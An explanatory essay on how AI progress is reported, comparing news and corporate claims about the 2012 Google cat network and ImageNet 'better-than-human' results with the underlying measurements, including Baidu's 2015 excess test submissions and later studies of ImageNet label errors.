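In the factsheet *An Industry-Led Debate*, Brennen and Nielsen examined eight months of AI reporting in six mainstream British news outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles focused on industry products, announcements and initiatives, and 12% mentioned Elon Musk, according to the Reuters Institute's summary, *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*. Industry sources, mostly chief executives and other senior managers, appeared nearly twice as often as academics and six times as often as people from government. The summary gives industry's share as a third of all articles, but Nielsen's later *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* gives the same 33% as a share of individual sources, which fits the original factsheet better.

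Journalists in the sample rarely questioned whether AI was the best solution to the problems they covered, which ranged from cancer to coffee delivery. In a companion analysis, the same team argued that such coverage leads readers to expect a "pseudo-artificial general intelligence", meaning "a collective of technologies capable of solving nearly any problem". Even if no single article makes that claim, a reader who repeatedly sees "AI" presented as the solution to different problems can easily conclude that one general ability solves them all.

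Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, counted coverage as hype only if it used language that raises expectations, such as "revolution" and "breakthrough", and media attention was also growing. Three trained graduate students coded 208 articles from the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal on 40 variables, with high agreement. The articles were published in the year to June 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Their tone was mostly cautious, and they dealt more with current uses than with distant futures. Coverage was more positive when the only people discussing an AI tool were its developers or sellers.

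That result supports the British finding about sources, but the sample comes from a quiet year. Coverage in the three papers had peaked in 2019 and did not surge again until 2023, so the sample can't show how the same papers report during a boom. The definition also leaves out the evidence behind a claim, so the coders would record hype language even if a newspaper used the word "breakthrough" for a real breakthrough.

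### Tone after ChatGPT

*The coverage of AI in the news media* (Sanguinetti, 2025) reviews 55 studies published between 2020 and 2025, which mostly describe coverage as positive, speculative and concerned with economics. Two of those studies found about six times as many articles on AI in the six months after ChatGPT's release as in the six months before. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) found that danger and risk took up a significantly larger share of coverage after the release.

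*The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) helps to interpret such trends by comparing 8,924 articles about AI with 4,000 articles that a search for "AI" returned but that were mainly about something else. The articles about AI came from 12 English-language outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East, and were published between January 2022 and September 2024. Two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, judged the tone of each article.

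In North America, an article about AI had a 33.1% chance of being negative, compared with 12.8% to 14.7% in the other regions. But North American comparison articles on other subjects had a 40.8% chance, so the region's more negative AI coverage doesn't suggest special hostility to the technology. The coding is the weak point. People checked the keywords that the models generated to sum up the moral of 100 stories, which is a different judgement from tone, and the two models' keyword rankings agreed only modestly.

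Studies of tone can reach opposite results. A commercial study of 12,000 articles from 2025, summarised in Middle East AI News' *Global AI coverage is optimistic, but audiences more cautious*, classed 57% of coverage as positive. *The guarded engagement loop* cites a large international study of headlines in which most were neutral and negative ones outnumbered positive ones. Both results can be right, because an article may be more positive than its headline and the two teams defined "neutral" differently.

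### Where exaggeration enters

In 1958 much of what newspapers printed about the perceptron closely matched what its inventor had written. Studies of health news have measured this pattern. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* compared journal articles from leading British universities with the press releases and news stories about them. It found exaggeration in 33% to 40% of the 2011 releases. Of the news stories, 81% overstated a causal claim when the release had done so, compared with 18% when it had not. The comparison is observational, and an exciting result may lead press officers and reporters to exaggerate independently, but the exaggeration was usually in the release before any journalist saw it.

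Some of the hype starts earlier, in academic papers. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of papers that evaluate AI, estimates that 52.5% of their conclusions are about "AI" as a class. A test of particular models can support such a conclusion only if those models are representative of AI in general. Across 18,565 papers, the odds of a paper drawing one rose by 23% a year. At that rate, if half the papers did so one year, about 55% would the next.

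Companies' statements are harder to check because there is often no independent record to compare them with, but medical devices are an exception. Clark, Kim and Aphinyanaphongs (2023), in *Marketing and US Food and Drug Administration Clearance of Artificial Intelligence*, compared the marketing of 119 devices with the summaries on which the US regulator had cleared them. The two were consistent for 80.6% of the devices, conflicted for 12.6%, and were debatable for 6.7%. In some cases they conflicted because the company advertised AI that the clearance did not cover.

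*How AI should be used in radiology* examines 139 statements of intended use for commercial AI products. Fifty-six contained disclaimers, and in 13 of these the disclaimer appeared to contradict the claim. Some companies offered help with diagnosis and added that the product was "not for diagnostic use". Both studies compare written statements with each other and do not measure how well the products read scans, which can be poor even when a company describes its clearance accurately.

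### The network that learned to recognise cats

To see how a result changes between the laboratory and the headlines, researchers have to compare a single claim with its original measurements rather than count articles. In June 2012, newspapers reported that a Google network had taught itself to recognise cats. *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (Le, Ranzato and colleagues, 2011) gives the measurements.

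The team took one still frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos and trained a network with a billion adjustable weights on them for three days, using 16,000 processor cores. The network was an autoencoder, which learns to turn a picture into a set of features and then rebuild the picture from them. Each of its three stages adjusted its weights to reduce

Σᵢ ( ‖W₂W₁ᵀxᵢ − xᵢ‖² + λ Σⱼ √(ε + Hⱼ(W₁ᵀxᵢ)²) ).

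Here xᵢ is the stage's input for picture i, W₁ turns it into features, and W₂ turns the features back into an input. The first term measures how far the rebuilt input is from the original. In the second term, H groups the features, and the sum is small when only a few groups respond to any one picture. The constant λ, set at 0.1, balances the two terms, and ε is a small constant. The formula uses no labels, and in that sense the network taught itself.

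The network had no output that meant "cat", so the researchers used labelled pictures to find the unit that best detected cat faces. The test set had 10,000 cat faces and 18,409 other pictures. They tried 20 thresholds for every unit and reported the best result, which was 74.8% correct. Answering "no cat" every time would have scored 64.8%, and the best unit in the same network before training scored 66%. Training had clearly taught the network something about cat faces, but its best unit still misclassified about 7,200 of the 28,409 pictures.

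A second experiment tested object recognition on the full ImageNet collection, which has about 22,000 categories instead of the contest's 1,000. The team added a classifier and trained the whole network on labelled pictures. The network named 15.8% of the test pictures correctly. The best earlier result was 9.3%, and random guessing would have scored less than 0.005%. The announcement's figure of 70% is the gain of 6.5 points divided by the earlier 9.3.

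The team also ran the network without first training it on unlabelled pictures, and it scored 13.6%. About two thirds of the gain therefore did not come from self-teaching. On an older version of ImageNet with 10,000 categories, however, the network beat the earlier best of 16.7% only when it was first trained on the unlabelled pictures. It scored 19.2% with that training and 16.1% without it.

Dean and Ng (2012) announced the work on Google's blog in *Using large-scale brain simulations for machine learning and A.I.* Markoff (2012) covered it for the New York Times in *How Many Computers to Identify a Cat? 16,000*.

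| | Paper | Google's announcement | New York Times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ImageNet | 15.8% | missing | missing |
| Gain over the earlier best | from 9.3%, or 70% in relative terms | 70% in relative terms | "roughly doubling" |
| Use of labelled pictures on ImageNet | stated | stated | missing |
| Result without unlabelled pictures | 13.6% | missing | missing |
| Accuracy of the cat unit | 74.8%, against 64.8% for "no cat" every time | missing | missing |

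Google itself made the most important omission, at the first step, by leaving out the network's 15.8% accuracy. Without that figure, readers could not tell that the network was wrong about more than five pictures in six. Dean and Ng also credited the whole improvement to unlabelled data, but the larger test only partly supports that claim. They compared the network to a "newborn brain" that watches YouTube for a week, although it had trained on still frames for three days.

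Markoff rounded a 70% improvement up to a doubling. He reported the ImageNet result alongside the statement that the machine had received no help in identifying features, which is true of the cat unit but not of the classifier. He also included several of the researchers' cautions. Andrew Ng, who led the project with Jeff Dean, called the comparison with synapses "loose and frankly awful" and said he suspected the right algorithm was still missing. Markoff also quoted the researchers' remark that the human visual cortex was a million times larger than their network.

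Shorter retellings had less room for this. Owano (2012) wrote in *Google team*, a Phys.org story, that computers "can teach themselves to recognize cats". Smithsonian Magazine titled its story *With No Human Supervision, 16,000 Computers Learn to Recognize Cats*, but wrote of "little human supervision" in the text.

Almost nothing in this chain is false. The network was a large advance on its predecessors, and bigger networks have proved more accurate, as Google expected. But "recognise" implies a reliability that nobody had measured. Learning without labels also caught the public's attention, but the network that won the ImageNet contest later that year learned from labelled photographs.

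### A general recipe and a general recogniser

Popular articles often present deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, as a general method of recognition. X, the Google laboratory where the cat project began, later described it as part of a larger change from computers that needed very specific instructions to AI systems that learn what to do by sorting through examples.

Much of this account is true. For decades, specialists in each field designed the features a program should look for by hand, such as certain kinds of edges in photographs. Google's network started from raw pixels and beat the best earlier result on 22,000 categories, even without training on unlabelled pictures. Markoff reported that Microsoft researchers had applied the same techniques to speech the year before. Researchers had already used backpropagation to train networks to read postal codes and to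 pronounce English. One training method did replace many hand-built ones, and LeCun, Bengio and Hinton had good reason to call it a general-purpose learning procedure in their 2015 review.

The method is general, but each network it produces is for a particular task. A network trained to read digits can't name dog breeds until someone collects labelled pictures of dogs and retrains it. The cat project's control experiments show how much its results depended on the data. When the team removed the training frames in which ordinary software detected a human face, the accuracy of the best face unit fell from 81.7% to 72.5%, no better than a simple filter. The results also depended on human design, since the accuracy of the best cat unit fell by about five percentage points without a hand-designed step that evens out local contrast.

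Popular accounts tend to move from discussing a training method to discussing a trained system without marking the change. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) cites a newspaper that described an image-captioning system as "mimicking human levels of understanding". Microsoft's 2015 announcement about ImageNet and Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 prediction about radiologists similarly encouraged people to infer a wider ability from a single task. Multimodal models have since made such accounts more accurate, because one trained model can attempt many visual tasks, though specialist systems still did better in 2025.

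### Does the hype-cycle curve fit?

Gartner's hype cycle makes a stronger claim than any count of articles, since it says that expectations rise, collapse and recover in a fixed order. Steinert and Leifer (2010), in *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, traced the curve to two older ideas. One is a burst of expectations that soon passes. The other is the technology S-curve, on which performance improves slowly at first, then quickly, and then levels off. One way to write their sum is

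V(t) = a·exp(−(t − t₁)²/2s²) + b/(1 + exp(−k(t − t₂))).

The first term is a hump of height a and width s, centred on time t₁. The second rises from zero to b around time t₂, at a speed that depends on k. If t₂ is late enough, their sum rises to a peak, falls to a trough and then rises to a plateau.

The formula adds a hump, which measures what people expect, to an S-curve, which measures how well a technology works, but nobody has defined a common unit for the two. An analyst can also choose its six constants freely, and so can fit it to many different histories after the event. If b is close to zero, the curve even fits a technology that never recovers.

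Testing the model therefore requires following many technologies over time. To do this, Steinert and Leifer combined Gartner's reports from successive years. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016) searched Gartner's technology databases for hype cycles and found that the evidence did not match Gartner's reports. Because the data were Gartner's, choosing a measure unfavorable to the company can't explain the mismatch. Vicsek and colleagues list further studies in which technologies went through several rounds of hype and disappointment, or in which excited language and the amount of coverage did not rise and fall together.

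Neural networks fit the curve badly because it has only one peak. Enthusiasm for them peaked after 1958, again in the late 1980s and again after 2012, with long declines in between. Someone who decides where one technology ends and the next begins after seeing the peaks can make almost any history fit. This weakens the defence that each wave could be a new technology with its own curve, although the perceptron, the backpropagation networks of the 1980s and the large networks of the 2010s did differ in important ways.

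In the 1990s researchers abandoned neural networks while such networks were reading millions of cheques a day. This also contradicts Gartner's explanation of the trough, which is that interest wanes because "experiments and implementations fail to deliver". Press attention lagged behind the technology again before ChatGPT. According to Corvinus University of Budapest, Vicsek pointed out that generative AI was technologically mature well before 2022, yet newspapers paid it relatively little attention.

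Even the date of the latest rise depends on the measure. Fast and Horvitz found that coverage rose sharply from 2009. Vicsek and colleagues, who counted only articles with AI as a main subject and followed coverage to 2024, described it as minimal until 2015. The surge of 2023 makes the earlier rise hard to see on the same chart.

### What readers believed

Newspaper coverage may not reflect what readers think, so Fast and Horvitz also examined the discussion site Reddit. They used their labelled paragraphs to train a program to detect fear of losing control of AI, then ran it on every Reddit post from 2010 to 2015 that mentioned artificial intelligence. Mentions of the fear became more common there too. This is some evidence that the newspaper reflected wider concerns, but Reddit users and reporters may have been reacting to the same events, and people can mention a fear without holding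 it.

Sanguinetti identified the link between coverage and public perception as a gap in the research, and many of the 55 studies acknowledged it too. The commercial study of 2025 coverage did survey 6,300 people in 19 countries and territories, and in most of those places the media were more excited about AI than the public. Readers evidently do not just absorb the tone of what they read. But their lower excitement does not show that they doubt the claims about AI's powers, since someone can dread AI because they believe those claims.

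Investors' beliefs may matter more than those of ordinary readers, but there is even less evidence about them. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* reports that, in one author's experience, press coverage of a start-up's research sometimes attracts investors. It also concedes that careless writing by researchers may have followed investors' interest in chatbots rather than caused it.

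An experiment could settle the narrower question about the cat network by showing one group of readers only the 70% improvement and another group both that figure and the 15.8% accuracy. Both groups would then estimate how often the network names an object correctly.

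## The claim of better-than-human accuracy on ImageNet

A few months after newspapers reported on the cat network, another network won the 2012 ImageNet contest by a wide margin, a result that has held up. Less than three years later, Microsoft reported a lower error rate on the contest's pictures than a person had achieved. That comparison was much weaker than the 2012 result, because the human score came from one man who had labelled 1,500 pictures.

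### Winning error rates from 2010 to 2017

*Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC) 2017* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2017) gives the winning error for every year of the contest. The table shows top-5 errors for systems trained only on the contest's own images. The entry counts cover all of the contest's tasks.

| Year | Entries | Winner in classification | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|---|
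| 2010 | 35 | NEC and two American universities | 28.2% |
| 2011 | 15 | Xerox | 25.8% |
| 2012 | 29 | University of Toronto | 16.4% |
| 2013 | 81 | Clarifai | 11.7% |
| 2014 | 123 | Google | 6.7% |
| 2015 | 157 | Microsoft | 3.6% |
| 2016 | 172 | a research institute of China's Ministry of Public Security | 3.0% |
| 2017 | 115 | Momenta and the University of Oxford | 2.3% |

Researchers usually call the 2012 winner AlexNet, after Alex Krizhevsky, who built it with Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton. Their paper, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012), describes a network with five convolutional layers and 60 million weights. Earlier winners had extracted hand-designed features from each picture and trained a separate classifier on them. AlexNet learned its features from the pictures, as LeCun's digit readers had done, but it trained on over a million labelled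 photographs and used graphics processors for the arithmetic.

The runner-up, from the University of Tokyo, had an error of 26.2%, or about 9,750 more errors than AlexNet on the 100,000 test pictures. To estimate how much chance affected the scores, Russakovsky and colleagues repeatedly resampled the test pictures and rescored the systems. The 99.9% intervals were 16.0% to 16.8% for AlexNet and 25.7% to 26.7% for the runner-up, so chance can't explain the difference. AlexNet also won the task of drawing a box around the labelled object, with an error of 34.2% against 50.0% for the next team.

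AlexNet's error is often reported as 15.3%, but that version was trained on additional ImageNet pictures, so it isn't fair to compare this figure with the scores of rivals that didn't have them.

The other methods had stopped improving. The best error without a deep network was 25.8% in 2011 and 26.2% in 2012, although the organisers changed some of the classes in between. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* estimates that AlexNet arrived roughly three years ahead of the earlier trend. The winning error fell by 2.4 points from 2010 to 2011 and by 9.4 points the next year, a drop that would have taken about four years at the earlier rate.

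Percentage points may be a poor measure of progress, because cutting an error rate from 2% to 1% is probably harder than cutting it from 50% to 49%. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the pace of AI progress, therefore repeated the calculation with the logarithm of the error rate and with its reciprocal. These put AlexNet four and six years ahead of the trend, respectively. AlexNet was a large jump by all of these measures, but none of the estimates reaches the ten years that the group was testing for, and all depend on a trend drawn through only two earlier contests.

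### Microsoft's 4.94%

In February 2015, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, a paper from Microsoft Research, reported a top-5 error of 4.94% on the 100,000 test pictures. Its subtitle was "Surpassing Human-Level Performance on ImageNet Classification", based on a published human error of 5.1%.

Microsoft got the figure by combining the outputs of six networks. The best single network had an error of 5.71% on the validation images, which is worse than the human figure. The combined system made no top-5 errors in 113 of the 1,000 classes, but it missed 49% of the letter openers, 38% of the spotlights and 36% of the restaurants.

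The Microsoft team warned that the result did not show machine vision to be better than human vision at recognising objects in general, and that machines still made mistakes on everyday objects that people recognise easily. They credited the system's advantage partly to fine distinctions, such as identifying a bird as a coucal, which few people can do.

Some of the press left out Microsoft's warning. AIwire (2015) listed Microsoft's result alongside error rates of 4.8% from Google five days later and 4.58% from the Chinese company Baidu in May, and concluded that the latest systems had "better image recognition capabilities than people". The paper's discussion of its result had not made this exaggerated claim, although its subtitle encouraged it. Google had left out the important number when it reported on the cat network. A reader could still come away with the wider claim here, even though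 Microsoft published both numbers and the warning.

### The man behind the human score

The 5.1% is the error rate of Andrej Karpathy, then a doctoral student at Stanford who shared an office with the contest's organisers. Karpathy (2014) explains in *What I learned from competing against a ConvNet on ImageNet* that he wanted to put the 6.7% error rate of GoogLeNet, Google's 2014 winner, in perspective.

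He built a web page that showed a test picture beside a list of all 1,000 classes, with 13 example pictures for each class, and allowed five choices. He considered hiring workers on Mechanical Turk, and then paying students, before holding a "labeling party" with the experts in his laboratory. The task was still too hard after he used GoogLeNet's predictions to cut the list to about 100 classes. His colleagues kept overlooking the right class and had error rates of 13% to 15%.

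Andrej Karpathy practised on 500 validation pictures, then labelled 1,500 test pictures at about one a minute. He wrote that he had enjoyed only the first 200 or so. His error rate was 5.1%, or about 76 pictures, and GoogLeNet's on the same pictures was 6.8%, or 102. Russakovsky and colleagues confirm these numbers and sort both sets of mistakes by cause.

| Cause of the mistake | Karpathy | GoogLeNet |
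|---|---|---|
| Confusing similar breeds or species | 28 | 7 |
| Not realising that the right class was on the list | 18 | does not apply |
| Several listed objects in one picture | 12 | 24 |
| Too few example pictures of a class | 4 | does not apply |
| Small or thin object | 0 | 22 |
| Photographic filter | 0 | 13 |
| Drawing, toy, statue or other abstract form | 0 | 6 |

At least 46 of Karpathy's mistakes came from not knowing a breed or species, or from not remembering what was on the list, rather than from poor eyesight. Without those mistakes, his error rate would have been about 2%. GoogLeNet typically made different mistakes, such as missing the sunglasses on a standing person or failing on a picture whose colours someone had altered. An overall error rate counts a missed terrier breed and a missed pair of sunglasses equally, so two systems with equal scores can have very different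 abilities.

A second annotator, who had practised on only 100 pictures, labelled 258 and had an error of 12.0%. About half of these mistakes came from not considering the right class. Karpathy updated his article in February 2015, after the first reports of machines beating his score, to say that human accuracy "is not a point" and depends on effort and expertise. He thought a group of very dedicated experts might reach an error of 3%, with about 2% as an optimistic limit.

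In a small sample of 204 pictures that two annotators both labelled, Russakovsky and colleagues found that both people were wrong on 2.4%, while GoogLeNet's error was 4.9%. This comparison favours the people, because they had ten guesses between them and GoogLeNet had five. The 2015 claim, however, compared one person with six combined networks, which favours the machine.

People without training do much worse. In AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet image classification* (2020), five people took Karpathy's test and had error rates between 11% and 26%, with a median of 19%. They were friends and staff rather than a random sample, and they worked only as long as they had the patience. AlexNet had already beaten that median in 2012, but no system beat Karpathy's hypothetical group of experts until the 2016 or 2017 contest.

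### Is a gap of 0.16 points more than noise?

Karpathy labelled a random sample of the test pictures, and another sample would have given him a slightly different score. The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error. For an error rate p on n pictures, it is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n).

Karpathy's standard error is √(0.051 × 0.949/1,500) = 0.0057, or 0.57 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors to each side, so his error rate on all such pictures plausibly lies between 4.0% and 6.2%. Microsoft's sample is much larger, so its standard error is only √(0.0494 × 0.9506/100,000) = 0.0007, or 0.07 points, and its interval is 4.8% to 5.1%.

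The standard error of the difference combines the two:

√(0.57² + 0.07²) = 0.57 points.

The reported gap of 0.16 points is 0.28 standard errors. If the person and the machine had the same underlying error rate, random sampling would produce a gap at least this large in about 78% of comparisons. Two or three more correct answers from Karpathy would have reversed the order.

With 1,500 human answers, a machine's error had to be below about 4.0% to be clearly different from 5.1%. Microsoft's winning entry in the contest later that year, at 3.6%, was below that threshold. The February claim to have beaten Karpathy was therefore several months premature. The evidence that he had beaten GoogLeNet in 2014 was stronger than the evidence that Microsoft had beaten him. He led GoogLeNet by 1.7 points on the same pictures, and a lead that large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time if the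 two were equally good.

This calculation covers the choice of pictures but not the choice of person, which matters far more, since the two annotators differed by seven points. No formula can estimate from a sample of one how much people in general vary.

### Five trained people in 2020

Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, ran a much more thorough comparison with five people, all members of the research team. They replaced the contest's scoring with multi-label accuracy, which allows only one answer per picture and counts it as correct if it matches anything in the picture that has a class on the list. A correct answer is therefore not marked wrong for naming an object other than the labelled one.

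Three of the five spent three months preparing the answers by judging 182,597 different predictions that 72 networks had made on about 40,000 pictures. All five then trained on pictures outside the test, with exercises on difficult groups such as terriers and monkeys. They wrote a 400-page guide to the classes and consulted a judge of dog competitions. Finally, each labelled 2,000 pictures over 28 days, half from the ImageNet validation set and half from a newer set gathered in the same way. The table shows the results on the ImageNet validation pictures.

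| Participant | Multi-label accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Person E | 97.3% | 96.0% to 98.2% |
| Person C | 96.2% | 94.9% to 97.3% |
| Person D | 95.7% | 94.3% to 96.9% |
| FixRes, a network that also learned from a billion Instagram pictures | 95.5% | 94.0% to 96.7% |
| Person B | 94.7% | 93.1% to 96.0% |
| AdvProp, a network trained on ImageNet | 93.6% | 91.9% to 95.0% |
| Person A | 91.9% | 90.0% to 93.5% |
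| ResNet-50, an older standard network | 84.2% | 81.8% to 86.4% |

The best network of 2020 was in the middle of the human range. All five people did 3 to 9 percentage points better than the networks of early 2015. Under this scoring, the claim of better-than-human accuracy was wrong when companies first made it, at least for people with this much training.

People and networks also had different strengths. On the 590 classes of inanimate objects, the best person was right more than 99% of the time and the best network about 95%. People made most of their errors on animals, especially dogs. They would have outperformed networks for longer on a benchmark with fewer dog breeds and more household objects.

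There are two reasons for caution about the human scores. Persons A, B and C had seen the test pictures while preparing the answers. Memory probably made little difference, because they stopped looking at the pictures for six months before training, and D and E, who had never seen them, scored at least as well on average. More seriously, the people tested helped decide which answers were correct, and reviewed the labels again after the test. They knew the guide's distinctions because they had written it, whereas the networks had only the original labels to learn from.

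This result applies to the networks of its time. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) reports that by 2022 the best models exceeded 97% on these labels, which put them level with person E. The scoring rule can also be lenient. For example, *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) counts an answer as correct even if the reviewers had marked it "unclear".

### Baidu's extra submissions

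By the spring of 2015, the scores of the top-ranked companies differed by a few hundred pictures in 100,000. Anyone could submit answers to the contest's server outside the yearly competition, but no more than twice a week. The limit was meant to protect the withheld labels, because each score the server returned revealed a little about them.

Baidu's entry came from a five-member group led by Ren Wu. *Deep Image* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2015) describes the supercomputer the group built to train large networks on large images. On 11 May the group reported the 4.58% error that put it ahead of Google and Microsoft. Three days later the organisers noticed irregularities on the server.

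According to the organisers' notice on the contest's website, ImageNet (2015), a team from Baidu used at least 30 accounts to submit at least 200 times between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015. The rules allowed 48 submissions over those 24 weeks. The organisers told the team that its results were not directly comparable with anyone else's, and asked Baidu to stay out of the contest for 12 months.

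Wu apologised, but *A Look into Machine Learning's First Cheating Scandal* quotes his argument that the limit applied to each person, so a paper with five authors could use ten submissions a week. On that reading, 200 submissions in 24 weeks would have been acceptable, but the more than 40 that the team made in the five days from 15 to 19 March would still have broken the rule. His argument also does not explain why five people would need 30 accounts. In a letter to its staff, Baidu (2015) reported that Wu had directed junior engineers to exceed the limit. The company dismissed him.

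One way that repeated testing can inflate a score is that a team can submit many similar systems and report the best. Suppose 200 systems all had a true error of 4.6% and made unrelated mistakes. Their scores would vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.066 percentage points, and the best of the 200 would on average look about 0.18 points better than it was. A team that stayed within the limit would gain nearly as much, about 0.15 points from the best of 48. But similar systems make mostly the same mistakes, so the gain would be smaller in both cases.

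The other way is to use each score to decide what to build next, which is more powerful because the gains can add up. Suppose a change to the network has no real effect, but is equally likely to raise or lower the number of correct test pictures by ten. A team that keeps the lucky changes and discards the others gains five pictures per submission on average. That makes 240 pictures, or 0.24 points, after 48 submissions, and a full point after 200. A real team would gain less, because later changes would undo some of the earlier luck, but its network would still score better on this test set without being any better at recognising new pictures.

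Baidu's lead over Google was about 0.22 points. Nobody can tell from the published figures how much of it came from the extra submissions, and the organisers declined to interpret the results for any team.

### What the contest established

The contest's central finding is that the winning error fell from 16.4% in 2012 to 2.3% in 2017 on the same 1,000 classes, which removed about six mistakes in every seven. No plausible amount of sampling error or lucky resubmission could explain a fall that large, and the finding does not depend on the human baseline or on small leads between entries.

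Most teams switched to deep convolutional networks in 2013, and nine of them beat AlexNet's 16.4% error rate that year, which showed that AlexNet's success was not just one laboratory's luck. After 2013 it was no longer reasonable to doubt, as it had been in 2011, that networks would beat other methods on photographs.

The contest's other tasks help to show what the networks had learned. A classifier can sometimes name a boathouse correctly because it recognises a lake, but to draw a box around the boathouse it has to find the building. Russakovsky and colleagues found this weakness in the best results for each class from 2012 to 2014. For very large objects such as boathouses and mosques, accuracy was 96.4% when the systems only had to name the object, but 73.4% when they also had to locate it. Part of the success in classification therefore came from recognising the background.

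But the networks also became much better at locating objects. In the task of naming and locating one object, the winning error fell from 34% in 2012 to 6% in 2017. In object detection, which used 200 classes, the winning score (mean average precision) rose from 23% in 2013 to 73% in 2017. More training data explains only part of this rise. When Russakovsky and colleagues tested the same methods with smaller and larger training sets, each enlargement added 1 to 4 points, whereas the winning score rose by 21 points in the first year.

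In the last contest, in 2017, the four best classification teams were within 0.7 percentage points of each other, and faults in the test had begun to matter. The organisers' check of 1,500 pictures suggests that about 0.3% of the labels were wrong. If so, those labels could account for one in seven of the winner's mistakes.

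## Repeating the ImageNet test with corrected labels and new photographs

Since the last contest in 2017, researchers have repeated the ImageNet test in two ways. Some relabeled the original pictures to find out how many of the apparent mistakes were real. Others gathered new pictures of the same classes to find out how much of the accuracy depended on the original collection. Scores rose in some of these repeats and fell in others.

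### Relabelling between 2020 and 2022

ImageNet's original labels came from people who saw one proposed class at a time. In *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues relabeled the 50,000 validation pictures and had people compare several classes where the original label was in doubt. They used six networks to generate candidate labels and kept the original label wherever all six networks' predictions matched it. For each of the other 24,889 pictures, five paid annotators judged up to eight candidates at a time. The new set has 57,553 labels for 46,837 pictures, and the remaining 3,163 pictures have none.

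Recent progress looked slower on the new labels. Each point gained on the original labels came with a gain of 0.86 points on the new ones among the less accurate half of the networks, but only 0.51 points among the more accurate half.

Pictures of desktop computers help to explain this. More than three quarters of them also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, all of which are ImageNet classes. A system that recognised everything in these pictures and named one valid class at random would match the original label about 30% of the time. Two of the best networks matched it 71% of the time, so they had evidently learned which of these objects ImageNet's makers were usually searching for. Tsipras and colleagues found a similar effect in 650 of the 2,156 pictures with several objects. Most annotators chose a main object other than the labelled one in these 650, yet networks still gave the ImageNet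 label far more often than they would by chance. A network can raise its score by learning that the ImageNet label for a soldier in a spiked helmet is "pickelhaube" and not "military uniform", without getting any better at recognising either.

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for wrong labels directly. An algorithm flagged 5,440 validation pictures whose labels a network had given a low probability, and five Mechanical Turk workers examined each one. They confirmed 2,916 errors, or 5.83% of the validation set. That figure includes 597 pictures for which most workers thought both the original label and another were valid. It excludes any errors among the pictures that the algorithm did not flag, which nobody checked.

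Correcting these errors did not change the ranking of the networks. But on the mislabelled pictures, larger networks matched the wrong labels more often than smaller ones, and the corrected labels less often. Northcutt and colleagues calculated that ResNet-18, a small network, would score higher than the larger ResNet-50 on corrected labels if the share of originally mislabelled pictures rose by 6%.

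For *When does dough become a bagel?*, five reviewers at Google examined all 676 apparent mistakes that one large network had made under the multi-label scoring of Shankar and colleagues. They judged that in 298 cases the answer was correct or unclear, or the label was at fault. In one picture, the network had answered "taxi" for a car whose only obvious sign of being one was its yellow colour. The reviewers identified the city from a bridge in the background, searched for pictures of its taxis and found the same model with the same style of number plate.

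This review raised the network's measured accuracy from 96.3% to 97.9%. But the reviewers classed about 40% of the remaining 378 mistakes as major, meaning a person who understood the classes would find them obviously wrong. For example, the network labeled pieces of dough as a jigsaw puzzle.

### How seven annotators relabelled the whole validation set

*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger effort at the Czech Technical University in Prague. Seven annotators, aged 16 to 50, relabelled all 50,000 validation pictures from scratch to produce ReImageNet. They were not wildlife experts, but the team trained them and, where possible, assigned them classes they already knew something about.

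The team divided the 1,000 classes into 97 groups, such as terriers or birds, so that each annotator could compare similar classes. Before labelling anything, the annotator looked through the pictures in a class and wrote a definition that fitted them, because the pictures in some classes do not match the class name. The class "tiger cat", for instance, contains striped house cats, small wild cats called oncillas, and tigers.

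The annotator then drew a box around each object and gave it one or more labels. Software suggested up to five boxes and showed the 20 classes that another network ranked as most likely. The team first asked for labels on every visible object, but some objects were only a few dozen pixels across, so the labels depended on how hard each annotator looked. The team then limited the task to objects that a person notices immediately.

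To check consistency, the team secretly gave several annotators the same pictures. The team kept changing the definitions as new problems came up, so it began a second pass through the whole set, which was unfinished at publication. In this pass the annotators also saw suggestions from multimodal models. The team expected only minor changes.

Some of the corrections are obvious, such as that of a picture labelled "pier" that shows a suspension bridge and a cliff. Others were harder, and the team had to trace one photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah to establish that a snake labelled "Saharan horned viper" was a sidewinder, a nearly identical American species.

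### Where the 12% comes from

The team sorted the pictures by how many valid labels they have and whether the original label is one of them.

| Valid labels in ReImageNet | Original label valid | Original label wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 28,685 | 2,763 | 31,448 |
| Several | 15,279 | 1,387 | 16,666 |
| None | 0 | 1,886 | 1,886 |
| All pictures | 43,964 | 6,036 | 50,000 |

The original label is wrong for 6,036 of the 50,000 pictures, or 12.1%. A third of the pictures (33.3%) have several valid labels, and 3.8% show none of the 1,000 classes. These groups overlap, and almost a third of the wrong labels belong to pictures that show none of the classes.

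The contest's organisers had found only five wrong labels among 1,500 test pictures. At a rate of 12% they would have found about 180, so chance cannot explain the difference. The organisers probably applied a looser standard, checking only whether each label was plausible, and the sidewinder labelled as a horned viper would pass that check.

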